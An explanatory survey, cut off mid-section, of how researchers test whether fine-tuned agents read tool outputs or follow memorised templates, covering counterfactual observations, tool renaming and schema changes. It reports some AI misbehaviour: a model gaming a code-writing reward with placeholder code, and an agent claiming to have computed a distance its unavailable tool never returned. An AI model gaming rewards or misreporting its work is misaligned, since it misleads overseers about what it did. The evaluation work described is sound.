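# Testing whether fine-tuned multimodal agents read tool outputs or follow memorised templates

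## What it means for an agent to read a tool's output

A multimodal agent is a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text) that can call outside programs, known as tools. A tool might enlarge part of a picture, transcribe printed text, run code or search the web. Developers usually fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a narrower set of tasks, so that it calls its tools at sensible moments and in the right format. A fine-tuned agent can make all the right calls and still base its answer on something other than what the tools return. Researchers have built many tests of whether agents use their tools' outputs, and every test depends on some idea of what it means to read an output.

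### The agent loop

A run starts with a question and usually an image. The model writes some reasoning and then either answers or makes a tool call, which is a message that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's context. The context is everything the model can draw on when it writes its next word. The model then continues with another call or an answer. The full record of a run, from question to answer, is called a trajectory.

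*DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can either run Python code or search the web. The code can return a transformed image, a measurement or an error log, and an image search returns five matching web pages. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simpler agent that can only crop and zoom. The model writes the coordinates of a box and gets back an enlarged crop of that part of the picture.

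The loop is easy to put in symbols. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, do so for crop-and-zoom, and with a single call their version comes down to two lines:

O = E(I, T)

Y = f(I, Q, T, O)

Here I is the image, Q the question, T the tool call, E the tool, O the observation and Y the answer. The observation is one of four inputs to the answer, and nothing in the loop forces the answer to depend on it.

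### What the training pays for

Training could force it, so it matters what the two usual methods reward.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories trains the model to imitate recorded successful runs, usually from a stronger model. Hong and colleagues collected theirs from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept a trajectory only if the final answer was correct and the code ran without errors. This filter doesn't check where the answer came from, so a trajectory passes even if the stronger model saw the answer in the image and made an unnecessary tool call.

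During SFT the model pays a penalty, the loss, for each token (word or piece of a word) of the recording to which it gave a low probability. But developers normally leave the observation's tokens out. The agent of Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tool Use for Agentic Change Visual Question Answering in Remote Sensing*, shows how this works. It answers questions about what changed between two remote-sensing images of the same place, and its loss is

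−(1/|A|) × Σ log p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in A,

where x is the images and the question, z is the conversation that follows, and A is the set of positions that count. For a run with a tool call, A holds the tokens of the call and of the final answer. The observation's tokens are not in A. They do remain among the earlier tokens z₁ … zₜ₋₁, so the model can use them when it predicts the answer.

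In outcome-only reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own trajectories instead of imitating recorded ones, and a program scores them by the final answer alone. In *Search-R1*, an early text-only case, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a search agent whose whole reward is whether its answer string matches the reference. They also mask the retrieved text, so only tokens the model wrote enter the objective. Zheng and colleagues do the same with image crops.

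*VerlTool* (2025) calls masking tool-output tokens typical and gives good reason for it, since the model being trained did not produce these tokens and optimising on them can destabilise the run. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds that, for an agent that queries databases, training on returned rows would reward the model for memorising the database's contents.

So neither method directly rewards reading, though training can still reward it indirectly. If copying a number from the observation makes the right answer more probable, training on the answer will strengthen the copying. But it will also strengthen anything else that makes the right answer more probable, and where the image already shows the number, copying may add little.

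A reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish attempts that used the tool's result from attempts that ignored it. Zheng and colleagues use GRPO, an RL method that samples several attempts at each question (16 in their case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and score 1 point each, while the other four score 0. The average is 0.75, so each correct attempt scores 0.25 above it, whether all 12 used the tool's result or only three did. Zheng and colleagues' full reward also includes a term for correct format and a bonus for attempts that reach the right answer with at least one zoom. A correct attempt gets the same bonus even if it zoomed in on the wrong corner of the image.

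In a pilot run, Hong and colleagues gave a model a bonus of this kind for writing code. The model eventually settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which left no output to read. Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome-only RL causes milder forms of this problem in visual agents generally, because it rewards useful and useless calls alike. Testing that hypothesis would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

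Some developers do train on observations. *ECHO* (2026) adds a loss for predicting what a computer terminal will print, but its weight has to stay small. At 0.1 the agent's performance levels off or gets worse, and at 0.2 runs can collapse into actions whose output is easy to predict and no longer useful. Predicting an observation is also a different skill from using one. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) replaced the true observations used as training targets with mismatched ones, and found that agents came to solve a wider range of tasks even when the reward carried no information about the environment. A task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded.

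### One invoice, three routes

In a hypothetical case, an agent gets a photograph of an invoice and has to state the total. It calls a text-reading tool, which returns {"total": 418.20}, and correctly answers 418.20. The agent could have arrived at that answer in at least three ways.

The agent may have read the observation, which here means that its answer depends on the observation's content in the way the task requires. An agent that reads the observation finds the total, whatever its value and however the tool presents it, and reports it.

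The agent may instead have followed a template, a fixed wording or pattern from training that it produces whatever the observation says. Perhaps the training set was full of invoices from one supplier with a flat fee of 418.20, and the agent learned to make the call and then write that number. A subtler kind of template fixes only a slot, so the agent copies whatever follows the characters "total": without understanding what the figure is. This does use the observation, but it is brittle and falls short of reading.

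The last possibility is that the agent got the answer from a source other than the tool's output. The total is printed on the invoice, so the agent may have read it there. It may also have memorised the supplier's prices. If the question came with four answer options, perhaps only one was believable.

Two changes to the observation distinguish these routes. A format-change test keeps the value but changes the layout, so the tool might return a line of plain text reading "Amount payable: 418.20". A counterfactual replacement changes only the value, so the tool returns {"total": 481.20}.

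| Route | New layout, value still 418.20 | Same layout, value now 481.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the observation | 418.20 | 481.20 |
| Template with a stored answer | 418.20, unless the old layout was the trigger | 418.20 |
| Template with a fixed slot | Wrong or missing answer | 481.20 |
| Another source | 418.20 | 418.20 |

Only an agent that reads the tool's output is expected to give 418.20 in the middle column and 481.20 in the last one. Both tests are needed because an agent that never looks at the tool's result can pass the format-change test perfectly, and one that copies from a slot passes the replacement test. Even together, the tests may not distinguish an agent that recalls a stored answer from one that uses another source, since both can give the same results in both columns. To separate those cases, a tester has to remove something, such as the image or the answer options.

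### Why accuracy cannot tell the routes apart

Every row of the table gives 418.20 on the original invoice, and a benchmark marks all of them correct. Adding more invoices of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them, because an agent that reads the tool's output on 90 of 100 invoices and one that reads the photograph on 90 both score 90%.

This matters because, on many benchmarks, an agent can often get the answer from other sources. In *MMGist* (2026), models given visual benchmark questions without the pictures scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions give the answer away in their wording or options, and others ask for facts the model has already learned. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that in every pairing of model and benchmark it tried, accuracy without images was more than half of accuracy with them. A model that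 can answer without the image does not need an enlarged crop of it either, and Wang and colleagues find that visual agents often answer correctly without useful tool output.

### The image is still there

In a text-only task, the tester can ask a search agent about an event that happened after its training data ended, or about a made-up company, so that the search result is almost the only source of the answer. Ruling out other sources is much harder with images. A crop is computed from the picture the model already has (O = E(I, T)), so it contains nothing that was not in the original file. It helps by making small or blurred details legible. How much it helps depends on how well the model could already see those details, which varies from question to question.

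The photograph also complicates the replacement test. If the tool returns 481.20 and the photograph shows 418.20, a careful agent that can read the photograph accurately might well trust it over the tool. The prediction in the table assumes that the agent can't check the tool's output against the photograph. A tester can make that assumption true by making the total illegible in the photograph, or can avoid the conflict by altering the photograph to match the tool's output.

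When a tool's output conflicts with the image or with the agent's existing answer, it is hard to predict which the agent will follow. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a simulated object-detector message saying that an object plainly present in the picture had not been found. The model's probability that the object was visible averaged 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the message agreed with the picture, so a false observation can override the image. But in a sample of the study's ordinary runs with real tools, the tool was wrong in 309 calls where the agent already had the right answer, and the agent's answer became wrong in only 43 of them. These counts are rough, because a model did the labelling and two labelling runs disagreed on 35% of the rows.

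### What an unchanged answer can mean

In the other 266 cases, the agent may have ignored the tool's output. It may also have compared the output with the picture and rejected it, which is the best kind of reading. The answer alone does not show which happened.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that agents sometimes read a tool's output and reject it. They had 14 models solve arithmetic problems with a code tool and falsified the numbers it returned. When the error was between 1% and 100% of the true value (changing 418.20 to 481.20 is an error of about 15%), the agents gave the false number as their answer in 35.5% of cases on average. For larger errors the rate fell to 24.5%. The size of the error would make no difference to an agent that ignored the tool, so the 11-point gap has to come from runs in which the agent noticed the false number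 and rejected it partly because the error was large. Nearly every model also made extra tool calls when the results were false.

A model can also express doubt about a number and still adopt it. In runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted the false number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time.

Saturation can explain some unchanged answers. If the model is already 99% sure of the total from the photograph, a correct observation adds almost nothing, and swapping it for an irrelevant one may change almost nothing. A replacement test is therefore much less informative when the agent sticks to 418.20 than when it answers 481.20, a number it almost certainly got from the tool because it had no other source.

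### Calling by rote and ignoring the result

Memorising how to call a tool and ignoring what it returns are separate faults, but they are easy to confuse because both make an agent look mechanical.

The remote-sensing agent chooses tools by rote, but its answers depend on what the tools return. Bazi and colleagues fixed in advance which tool goes with each type of question, and the trained model followed this scheme correctly on all 3,970 test questions that needed a tool. On questions about the proportion of land that changed, it scored 99.83% with expert-made maps as the tool's input and 63.40% with maps predicted by another model. Answering without a tool gave 50.34%. An agent that ignored the tool's output would have scored the same with both sets of maps.

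Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found more mixed results in a text-only agent trained by SFT. It did badly when they replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, which points to memorised calls, but it could still get information from results presented as a table or a raw log instead of the usual structured format. However, the same kind of agent treated a message telling it to switch tools as if the call had succeeded. The researchers guess that clean demonstrations, in which every observation confirms the previous step, teach a model to carry on regardless. If so, an agent may read only the results it expects.

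The clearest cases of the opposite fault, in which a model writes a new call but ignores the result, come from mathematics. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write new code for each problem, so the calls can hardly be memorised templates. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases and found that when a model's reasoning disagreed with the code's result, the model kept to its own reasoning more than half the time. Across four models and four sets of problems, at least 15% of wrong answers came from discarding a correct result. In one of these, the model reasoned that the answer was 18, the code correctly returned 17, and the model still answered 18.

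## Tests that change the instructions and tool names

To check whether an agent has memorised its tool calls, researchers reword the instructions or rename the tools without changing the task. An agent that follows its instructions should then do about as well as before, while one that follows a template should keep making the old calls. These format-change tests alter what the agent sees before it calls a tool, so they mainly test whether it calls tools by rote.

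### New rules for old tasks

An influential test of this kind involves no tools. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained the vision-language model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed one rule in each. In a card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test requires relative ones such as "slightly left".

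Each task has a text version and a visual version, in which the model must recognise the cards or landmarks in a picture. Chu and colleagues started from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that had already been through some SFT. They continued training it with either more SFT or outcome-only RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The scores below are the percentages of card games solved and of single navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rule.

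| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The most striking result is in navigation, where the starting checkpoint could already use relative directions and further SFT on compass directions almost eliminated that ability. RL improved results in every row, but the model still solved only 15% of card games under the new rule.

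Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rules fixed and changed the pictures. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on cities around the world. RL raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2% on the cards and from 16.7% to 77.8% on the routes, while SFT lowered the scores to 13.7% and 11.1%. In the card game, RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, and SFT made it worse. The researchers suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. If so, a multimodal agent can fail a format-change test because it has become worse at recognising images, rather than because it has memorised a template.

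The paper's evidence about RL is weaker than its title suggests. In these experiments, a checking program commented on each answer, and the model could then try again. In the text version of the card game, RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten rounds of this, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. A checkpoint that had been through too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after RL.

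### The frozen prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training data instead of SFT itself. If every training prompt gives the face cards a value of 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly in training. It learns to use only the cards, because they are the only part of the prompt that varies. Lin and colleagues call a prompt with such fixed instructions a frozen prompt.

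The tests of this idea used a text version of the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training examples for Sokoban used the commands up, down, left and right. The renamed versions replaced these with digits, letters or arbitrary symbols, and the prompt explained what each one meant. After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each solved more than 90% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones. Early in training, the models had mostly used the commands the prompt asked for, so they lost this ability as training went on.

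A model may score zero because the new words confused it or because it kept solving the puzzle in the old ones. To tell which, Lin and colleagues built "Fake" environments, in which the prompt specifies digits but the scoring program accepts only the old words. A model that follows the prompt scores zero there, while one stuck in its template scores about as well as it did in training. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so both were ignoring the instruction and playing nearly as well as before. In the card game, Llama solved 71% of ordinary games, none when the face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the Fake version.

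This design is better than plain renaming because it lets us predict what a template-follower will do, not just that it will fail. It can also show that a model isn't following the template. Qwen's score in the card game fell from 61% to 23% when the face cards counted as 5. It scored only 1% in the Fake version, so it was not falling back on the old value, and a frozen prompt doesn't explain the drop. However, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average across all tests except the Fake one, and this choice may favour a checkpoint that still follows instructions.

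To fix this, they varied the prompts. For each Sokoban example, they chose four random words to stand for the four directions and stated the mapping in the prompt. For the card game, they gave the face cards several different values. The models then solved 84% to 92% of the renamed puzzles, and their Fake scores fell to zero. Qwen's score on ordinary puzzles fell only from 98% to 91%, and Llama's barely changed. In the card game, both models solved 64% to 72% of games in which the face cards counted as 5 or 7. Llama had earlier solved none of the games with those values.

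But varied prompts did not help much with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used, which counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen solved 7% of these games and Llama 6%. SFT on written-out reasoning instead of bare answers raised both models to 86%, and adding varied prompts raised them to 89%. Varied prompts alone probably failed because these face cards require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training games never contained. The original card test therefore changes the instruction and also makes the problem harder, so a low score on it is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks.

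Lin and colleagues trained RL models after a brief SFT warm-up, and these solved 80% and 76% of the same games. So SFT can match RL, at least on two text-only tasks. But the SFT models also benefited from RL, because their reasoning examples came from a model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each task.

### Renaming an agent's actions

An agent's list of available actions can easily stay the same from training to testing, because developers often collect trajectories in the environments that later serve as benchmarks, with the same action names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this problem, called PIPE. They applied it to 16 text-based environments from the benchmark collections AgentBench and AgentGym, including a simulated household, an online shop and SQL databases.

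PIPE puts a software layer between the agent and the environment. The layer replaces the action names wherever they appear in the opening prompt and later observations. When the agent uses a new name, the layer translates the call back and passes it on, so the environment runs as before. If the agent uses an old name, the layer rejects the call and returns an error.

Each agent works through the tasks three times. It first sees the original names. It then sees synonyms, such as "press" for "click", which several reviewers had checked to make sure that they made the task neither easier nor harder. Finally it sees meaningless symbols (z1, z2 and so on), with the descriptions of what each action does still in place. If s₀ is the original score and s₁ and s₂ are the scores with synonyms and symbols, the score gap is

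Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

and a large negative value means that the agent depended on the old names.

The largest gaps appeared in AgentBench's version of WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop for a product that meets a customer's requirements. AgentLM is a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on trajectories from AgentBench. The GPT models had no such training in this experiment.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
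|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14B has the best original score in the table and a gap of −57.44. This gap doesn't prove that it memorised the words "search" and "click", the only two action names in this environment. GPT-5-mini also drops in the last column, from 36.2 to 1.25, and it can't have memorised trajectories it never saw. The symbols may make the task harder for some models. Synonyms can also make it harder. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini fell from 21.9 to 6.68 with synonyms and 7.29 with symbols.

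A drop in the score therefore means little without a control, and the best control is the same model before fine-tuning. The AgentBench results lack one because Gu and colleagues did not test the Llama 2 models that AgentLM was based on. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned four models themselves and tested each before and after. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B in three of the environments, including ALFWorld, a simulated household, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

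| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Before | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| ALFWorld | After | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | Before | 60.08 | 55.28 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | After | 86.16 | 67.11 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | Before | 10.76 | 13.29 | 14.57 |
| WebShop | After | 86.41 | 80.43 | 84.71 |

In ALFWorld, training raised scores by five points with the familiar names but lowered them by more than ten with the unfamiliar ones. A benchmark that used only the familiar names would show the gain and miss the larger loss. Roughly half of the improvement or less remained after the renaming in SciWorld, compared with nearly all of it in WebShop. Fine-tuning on trajectories can evidently teach both memorised names and real skill, in proportions that vary with the environment.

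Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from few examples. SciWorld, with 26 action names, fits this idea, but AgentLM's collapse in WebShop, which has only two, does not. The environments are also hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides the number of actions, and several have only 20 or 25 test tasks, so a single task can move the score by four or five points.

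In one recorded WebShop run, the agent wrote "click", the environment replied that "click" was invalid and "press" was the word to use, and the agent wrote "click" again. In SciWorld, Gemma3-4B used an old name when it should have used a synonym 0.15 times per task before training and 13.22 times per task after. These agents are making a memorised call and also ignoring an observation, the error message from the environment. Lv and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the agent that took an instruction to switch tools as a sign of success.

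### Interface Reliance

The score gap measures how badly an agent does when the old names stop working. Gu and colleagues also wanted to know which name an agent prefers when both work, so they listed each action under its original name and a synonym and counted how often the agent used each. Their metric, Interface Reliance (IR), is

IR = exp[ (1/K) × Σ log( (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ) ], summed over the K tasks,

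where oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of calls with the original name and with the synonym in task k, and α is a small constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent used the original name about three times as often as the synonym in a typical task. Agents may favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, so the researchers ran every task with both orders and combined the results.

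The logarithm stops a few long tasks from dominating. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls with the original name in one task and one call with the synonym in another. With α = 1, the ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the long task. IR gives √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2.

In SciWorld, the four models that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned had IRs between 0.22 and 0.88 before training and between 2.65 and 7.69 afterwards. AgentLM-70B reached 9.91 in AgentBench's ALFWorld, but that test renamed the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which mark the parts of the agent's message, rather than the tools. The figure therefore reflects reliance on the message's layout.

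AgentLM-70B had an IR of 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop, even though its score there fell from 50.2 to almost nothing. Gu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a weak preference for either name, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The IR is also 1 if an agent uses only the original name in half of its tasks and only the synonym in the other half, or if it makes no recognisable call at all. Whatever the explanation here, an IR near 1 doesn't show that an agent can manage without the old names.

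Both measures are useful during training. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the training data, its score on a database task at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. Later the score with the new names recovered and the gap narrowed. In SciWorld the gap never closed. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score alone could easily pick one that fails when somebody renames a tool.

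### Changing more than the names

Tools can differ in how they divide up actions as well as in their names. An agent might control a thermostat through one tool that takes a zone, a mode and a temperature, through separate tools for heating and cooling, or through one large tool that controls everything in the house. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, wrote software that converts a set of tools into up to 32 variants and checks that each can carry out exactly the same actions. They tested nine open models on all 32 variants and two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13. They used the same 2,748 text requests for every variant and counted a run as a success only if it carried out exactly the right actions.

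Renaming the tools was one of the mildest changes. When random strings replaced the tools' names but the descriptions stayed the same, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%, and no other open model moved by more than three points. These models had no special training on the original names, so the result supports the view that most of the damage in PIPE's before-and-after comparisons comes from fine-tuning. However, the conditions differ from PIPE's, and GPT-5-mini's result is a reason not to assume that renaming is harmless.

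Restructuring the tools lowered scores far more. Merging all the tools for a device or service into one cut Gemma-4-12B's score from 79% to zero, while Qwen3.5-27B lost one point. The two closed models each scored 32 points lower on their worst variant than on their best. Liu and colleagues call this sensitivity "schema bias", where a schema is the formal description of a set of tools.

Some variants also require the agent to read an observation before it can act. In the transaction variant, the agent opens a transaction, receives an identifier, and must include it in each later call. In the discovery variant, the agent must first request a list of methods and their arguments, then call only methods on that list. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 77% of runs with the original tools, 28% with transactions and 7% with discovery. In the discovery variant, models typically called the right function with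 wrong argument values, which is consistent with guessing instead of consulting the list. Adding an instruction to use only the returned names, and not to guess, raised Qwen3-4B's success by 45 points. The newest Qwen models handled both variants without this instruction.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on either the original tools or a rotating mixture of seven variants. The table gives the untrained success rate in per cent and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

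| Variant | Untrained | SFT, original only | SFT, mixture | RL, original only | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Merged into one tool | 36 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Discovery | 7 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Training on the original tools, whether with RL or SFT, left most of the weakness in place. RL did no harm, but SFT lowered performance by 26 points on another variant, in which each merged tool covered one class of functions. These results support a weaker version of the contrast that Chu and colleagues drew, since RL preserved flexibility that SFT damaged but added little of its own.

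Training on the mixture improved performance on the variants it contained, on new combinations of those changes, and on close relatives such as a finer division of the same tools, but not on kinds of change that were missing from training. When Liu and colleagues applied the same rewriting to four existing benchmarks, RL on the mixture raised scores by an average of 3 points on the variants it had covered and 0.3 on the rest. This fits with the Sokoban result, where training on random words prepared the models for digits and symbols, since all are new names for the same four moves. Varied training data seems to prepare a model for a particular kind of variation, so an agent that passes a renaming test may still fail when its developers reorganise the tools.

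### Multimodal agents on an unfamiliar interface

All of the agents in PIPE and the schema study work with text. There is much less evidence about multimodal agents. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built PERIA, a visual agent with 18 tools for tasks such as reading text, cropping images and drawing paths on maps. In a side experiment, they gave PERIA's prompt and tools to three models released by other groups, without retraining them. The models all answered the same 10% sample of questions from 13 spatial reasoning benchmarks.

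| Model | Own interface | PERIA's interface | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 30.7 | 13.1 | −17.6 |
| VTool-R1-7B | 34.5 | 35.0 | +0.5 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 27.4 | 29.4 | +2.0 |

Mini-o3, which its developers trained to crop images over many turns, lost more than half of its score, as one would expect if its calls were tied to the format it learned. The other two models' scores hardly changed, but this doesn't prove that they adapted to the new tools, because a model that ignores its tools and answers from the picture would also score about the same on both interfaces.

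Even Mini-o3's fall is hard to interpret, because the switch changed the prompt, the number of tools and what they do all at once. Li and colleagues report no breakdown of its errors and no tool-free run for comparison. Their analysis of other models suggests that the call format is often not the main difficulty. They gave 300 cases that GPT-5 had solved with the 18 tools to Qwen3-VL models without special training in tool use. The 8B model failed 166 of them. Of those failures, 59.0% involved not making a necessary tool call, 30.7% came from tool outputs that misled it, and only 1.8% were format errors. An agent that does badly with new tools may therefore have memorised its old calls, or it may just be bad at choosing tools and using their results.

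A cleaner version of the experiment would follow PIPE. The tester would change only the crop tool's name and the labels of its inputs, and run the agent before and after fine-tuning. A Fake condition, in which the prompt gives the new name but the software accepts only the old one, would show whether an agent that failed with the renamed tool was still writing its old calls.

### What a correct call leaves open

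Suppose the invoice agent's text reader is renamed z1. An agent that understands the tool's description calls z1, gets back {"total": 418.20} and answers 418.20. It passes, but it may have taken the number from the photograph. An agent that keeps using the old name gets only an error, so the test doesn't show what it would have done with a proper result. A model can fail with renamed tools and still be able to use their results, as Lv and colleagues' agent showed.

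Passing a renaming test is stronger evidence of reading in environments like WebShop, where an agent can't buy the right shirt without using the product pages the shop returns. That evidence comes from the environment and not from the renaming, because the agent needs those pages under the original names too. With most questions about images, a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent used the tool output.

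### Failures and passes that mislead

A strict test can fail an agent that chooses the right action but writes the call in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the same tasks under a strict policy, where the environment rejected any call that broke the current format, and a lenient one, where it inferred the intended action and carried it out. When all the tools were merged into one, the lenient policy raised the success of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 38. Nearly all of the larger model's loss on this variant came from correct actions in the wrong format, typically because it called the old tool by name.

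Whether these count as false failures depends on the purpose of the test. They are real failures to follow the stated format, and they are what a tester checking for memorised calls needs to find. But they would badly mislead a tester who took the low score to mean that the model couldn't choose the right action or read a result. Reporting the scores under both policies separates these questions.

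The strict policy, which rejects malformed calls and lets the model retry, can also produce the higher score. Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher under it on one variant, which suggests that the model used the error messages.

The testing software can cause failures. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks, they had to make the conversation history show the agent's calls in the new format. If the history contained the original names, the model copied them in its next turn, and the software discarded those calls. A tester who missed this would wrongly attribute the model's use of the original names to its training.

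Loose scoring causes the opposite error. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two small Spanish-language models for computer security, with about 660 million and 1.1 billion parameters. A benchmark that looked for keywords gave them almost identical scores for tool use, 0.660 and 0.650. Santillana then gave each model the opening of a few examples from its own training data and required a well-formed tool call with a plausible argument that was not copied from the example. The smaller model passed all six times. The larger one never passed, on four to six examples at each checkpoint, because it only mentioned tools in ordinary prose, which the benchmark had counted as calls.

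A model can make well-formed calls automatically, even when it doesn't need a tool. Santillana also tried prompts that needed no tool but mentioned a shell command or the catalogue number of a known software flaw. The smaller model, which had scored perfectly on the strict check, answered these prompts without a call only 9% of the time.

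## Tests that change what a tool returns as text

A more direct way to test whether an agent reads its observations is to let it make its usual tool call and then alter the text that comes back. The tester's own software runs the tools and can return any text, so the test needs no access to the model's weights and works on commercial models as well as open ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes the basic control, which keeps the prompt, tools, step limit and sampling method the same and changes only the observation.

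The main studies all use text-only tasks, where the agent has no image to fall back on, so their results apply only partly to multimodal agents.

### Lookups in a scrambled database

Lv and colleagues, whose SFT agent coped with new layouts but not with an instruction to switch tools, designed their test so that an agent could get the answers only from the tools. They replaced every name and telephone number in a public database of places in Beijing with a random string. The agent has 12 tools for looking things up or calculating from the results. For example, to locate a place from its telephone number, it must look up the place's name and then use the name to look up the coordinates. The questions take one to six such steps, and the training and test questions draw on separate parts of the database.

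The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples, once by SFT on successful trajectories and once by RL. The RL reward was weighted 80% on the correct answer and 20% on the correct format. They then tested both versions on 880 questions.

Renaming a tool hurt the SFT model more than the RL model. When one tool's name became a random identifier, the SFT model's score fell from 82% to between 60% and 68%, depending on the tool, while the RL model's went from 91% to between 79% and 91%. Both models did worse when a tool kept its name but got a new description that ruled out its old use.

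The other tests kept the tools' names and changed their output. In the layout test, the tools returned the same values in a looser format. In others, one tool returned either nothing or an error message, while a second tool could do the same job. In the redirection tests, the message included an instruction to use another named tool or to repeat the call with a different value. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three tools that the researchers altered one at a time (the layout test has a single score).

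| Observation | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| New layout | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Empty result | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Redirection to another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Redirection to another value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |

Neither trained model had trouble with the new layout, but the SFT model lost about 25 points when the tool redirected it. The loss is larger on questions that need the altered tool, because the scores cover all 880 questions, including many that never need it.

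In one recorded run, the distance tool returned an error stating that it now required "mode=3". The RL model repeated the call with that value. The SFT model mentioned the new mode, made up a meaning for it, and looked up a name instead. In another run, the distance tool was unavailable and had no substitute. The SFT model claimed to have calculated the distance and gave a figure of 10343.2. It refused to answer 0.2% of such questions, compared with 12.2% before training. The RL model did identify the tool failure, but in one case it then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres.

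An agent can therefore pass a format-change test without fully reading its observations. The SFT model did take values from the tools' output, since it could not have guessed random strings. But it only copied from the place where it expected a value, and when that place held something unexpected, it continued as if it had received the value.

The layout change was also mild. Lv and colleagues describe Markdown tables and raw logs, but their printed example only changes {"location": "116.35,40.22"} to {location is 116.35,40.22}, which keeps the label, the braces and the value in place.

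RL may have helped simply by exposing the model to failures. The RL model made its own mistakes during training and received error codes for them, whereas the SFT demonstrations contained only successes. PAFT, the training remedy that Lv and colleagues propose, adds failures to the SFT data. The overall pattern reappeared when the researchers retrained both models with a live driving-distance service, so it doesn't depend on the simulated tools.

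An agent can also copy a number correctly and then misuse it. In one test, a price tool's new description set the discounted price at 0.1 times the original instead of 0.5 times. The tool returned 18.8, so the original price was 188. The SFT model stated the new factor but wrote "18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0" and answered 94, which is the result for a factor of 0.2. Another price tool had used that factor in training.

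### The Active Exploration Score

Accuracy doesn't show how an agent reacted to a failed call, so Lv and colleagues also calculated an Active Exploration Score (AES):

AES = e^−(n − 1)

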